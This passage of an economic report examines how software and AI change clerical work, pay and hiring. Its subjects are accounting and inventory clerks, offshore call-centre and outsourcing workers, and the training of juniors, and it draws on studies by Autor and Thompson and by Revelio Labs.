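| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 (+39%) | $12.43 (−13%) |

Their explanation has two parts. First, tasks differ in how much expertise they need, and a person who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round. Second, each worker has to do every task in the job that machines don't. When software took over basic bookkeeping, the work left for accounting clerks was mostly problem-solving. Fewer people could do it, so pay rose and the number of clerks fell. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking. More people could do the job, so employment grew and pay fell.

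Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They then rated the expertise of each task by its wording, on the theory that descriptions of expert tasks use rarer words from specialised fields. Relative to other jobs, occupations whose remaining tasks had become more expert tended to have rising pay and falling employment, while those whose tasks had become simpler tended to have the reverse. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, though their pay did not fall.

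They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. They rule this out by assuming that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, the amount customers buy rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. That assumption is doubtful for bookkeeping, since a business needs only one set of accounts.

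The pay figures also compare averages for an occupation, and almost nobody who was a clerk in 1980 was still one in 2018. Suppose an office has ten clerks, three earning $9 an hour and seven earning $15, for an average of $13.20. If the three lower-paid clerks lose their jobs, the average rises 14% to $15, although nobody got a raise. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes accounting clerks' work as more selective, more specialised and better paid, which is true of the occupation but may not be true of the people who left it.

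AI seems to be continuing the same pattern for bookkeepers. Accountants who use it spend less time on data entry, the simplest part of the job, and most of the mistakes the strongest agents still make are errors of judgement. On this theory, there should be fewer bookkeepers, and those who stay should eventually earn more. AI could raise or lower paralegals' pay. If it takes over research and drafting and leaves them with filing and organising, their pay could fall even as their numbers grow. The latest rise in the number of paralegals is therefore not necessarily good news for them, and judging how they are faring requires data on pay as well as jobs.

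### Workers in offshore centres

The evidence on offshore workers is mostly about call centres. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, uses the company's workforce data to follow call-centre workers after they leave. Worldwide, call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In middle-income countries, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

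These shares count only people who moved to another job, so they leave out anyone who didn't find one. They also include people who left by choice, who are hard to distinguish in the data from people whose employers pushed them out. Even so, they are the closest thing to outcome data for offshore workers, and they don't support the idea that displaced staff generally move up into the better jobs that technology creates.

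Offshore payment processors and claims clerks may not be in the same position as call-centre workers. According to Revelio Labs, call centres in the countries where they work have stalled or shrunk, while other white-collar work has kept growing. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which does back-office processing as well as answering calls, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the industry is still expanding but now has difficulty creating entry-level openings, which seems similar to the American hiring slowdown.

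Fortune separately reported a more optimistic argument from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. He says that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the effect should appear first in the Philippines and India, yet between 2021 and July 2026 unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. This is a weak test because 2021 was a pandemic year, so unemployment would probably have fallen anyway. The Philippine labour force is also so large, at around 50 million, that if a tenth of the outsourcing workers lost their jobs and none found another, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

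Workers at banks' and law firms' own offshore centres are probably the hardest to trace. The cuts at Baker McKenzie and Standard Chartered both extend to such centres, but there is no account of where the workers went in either case.

### People who were never hired

Young people who would have entered these jobs are the hardest group to follow. The 19% gap in young Americans' employment between more and less exposed jobs doesn't show what they did instead. Most seem to be working, perhaps in jobs with lower pay or few prospects.

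In a country that links education and employment records, a researcher could start by comparing the jobs and earnings, two years after graduation, of everyone who finished an accounting or paralegal course in 2019 and in 2025. Graduates in less exposed subjects would serve as a check on whether the whole job market had weakened. The study would also include people who never entered the occupation, whom every payroll comparison of clerks misses.

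Juniors who do get hired may learn less, because AI takes over the routine work they used to learn from. This also matters to employers, because experienced accountants were better than junior ones at knowing when to overrule the software, and they got that experience partly by doing the work by hand. There is very little evidence on how firms now train juniors. Crosman (2026), in *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?*, reports the view of Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, that companies need new ways to combine apprenticeship with the use of AI. The advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have measured whether any particular method works. The Minnesota experiment on law students' reasoning was too short to settle the question.

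A firm that trains too few people may not notice for years. Suppose it needs 20 experienced reviewers and loses three a year. It hires ten juniors a year, and three of each intake become reviewers after five years. If it halves its intake, it will still have 20 reviewers five years later, because the juniors it hired before the cut will have replaced those who left. After that it gains an average of only 1.5 reviewers a year, so after four more years it is six short. It can recruit from rivals, unless they have cut their intakes too. Better AI might reduce the number of reviewers it needs by then, and a firm that halves its intake today is relying on that.

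The direct way to test for lost skill would be to ask juniors, after two or three years in the job, to find planted errors in accounts or contracts without using AI. The results would show whether those who trained with AI catch fewer errors than those who trained without it. Firms introducing AI one office at a time could run this test cheaply, but only while some offices still train people without it.
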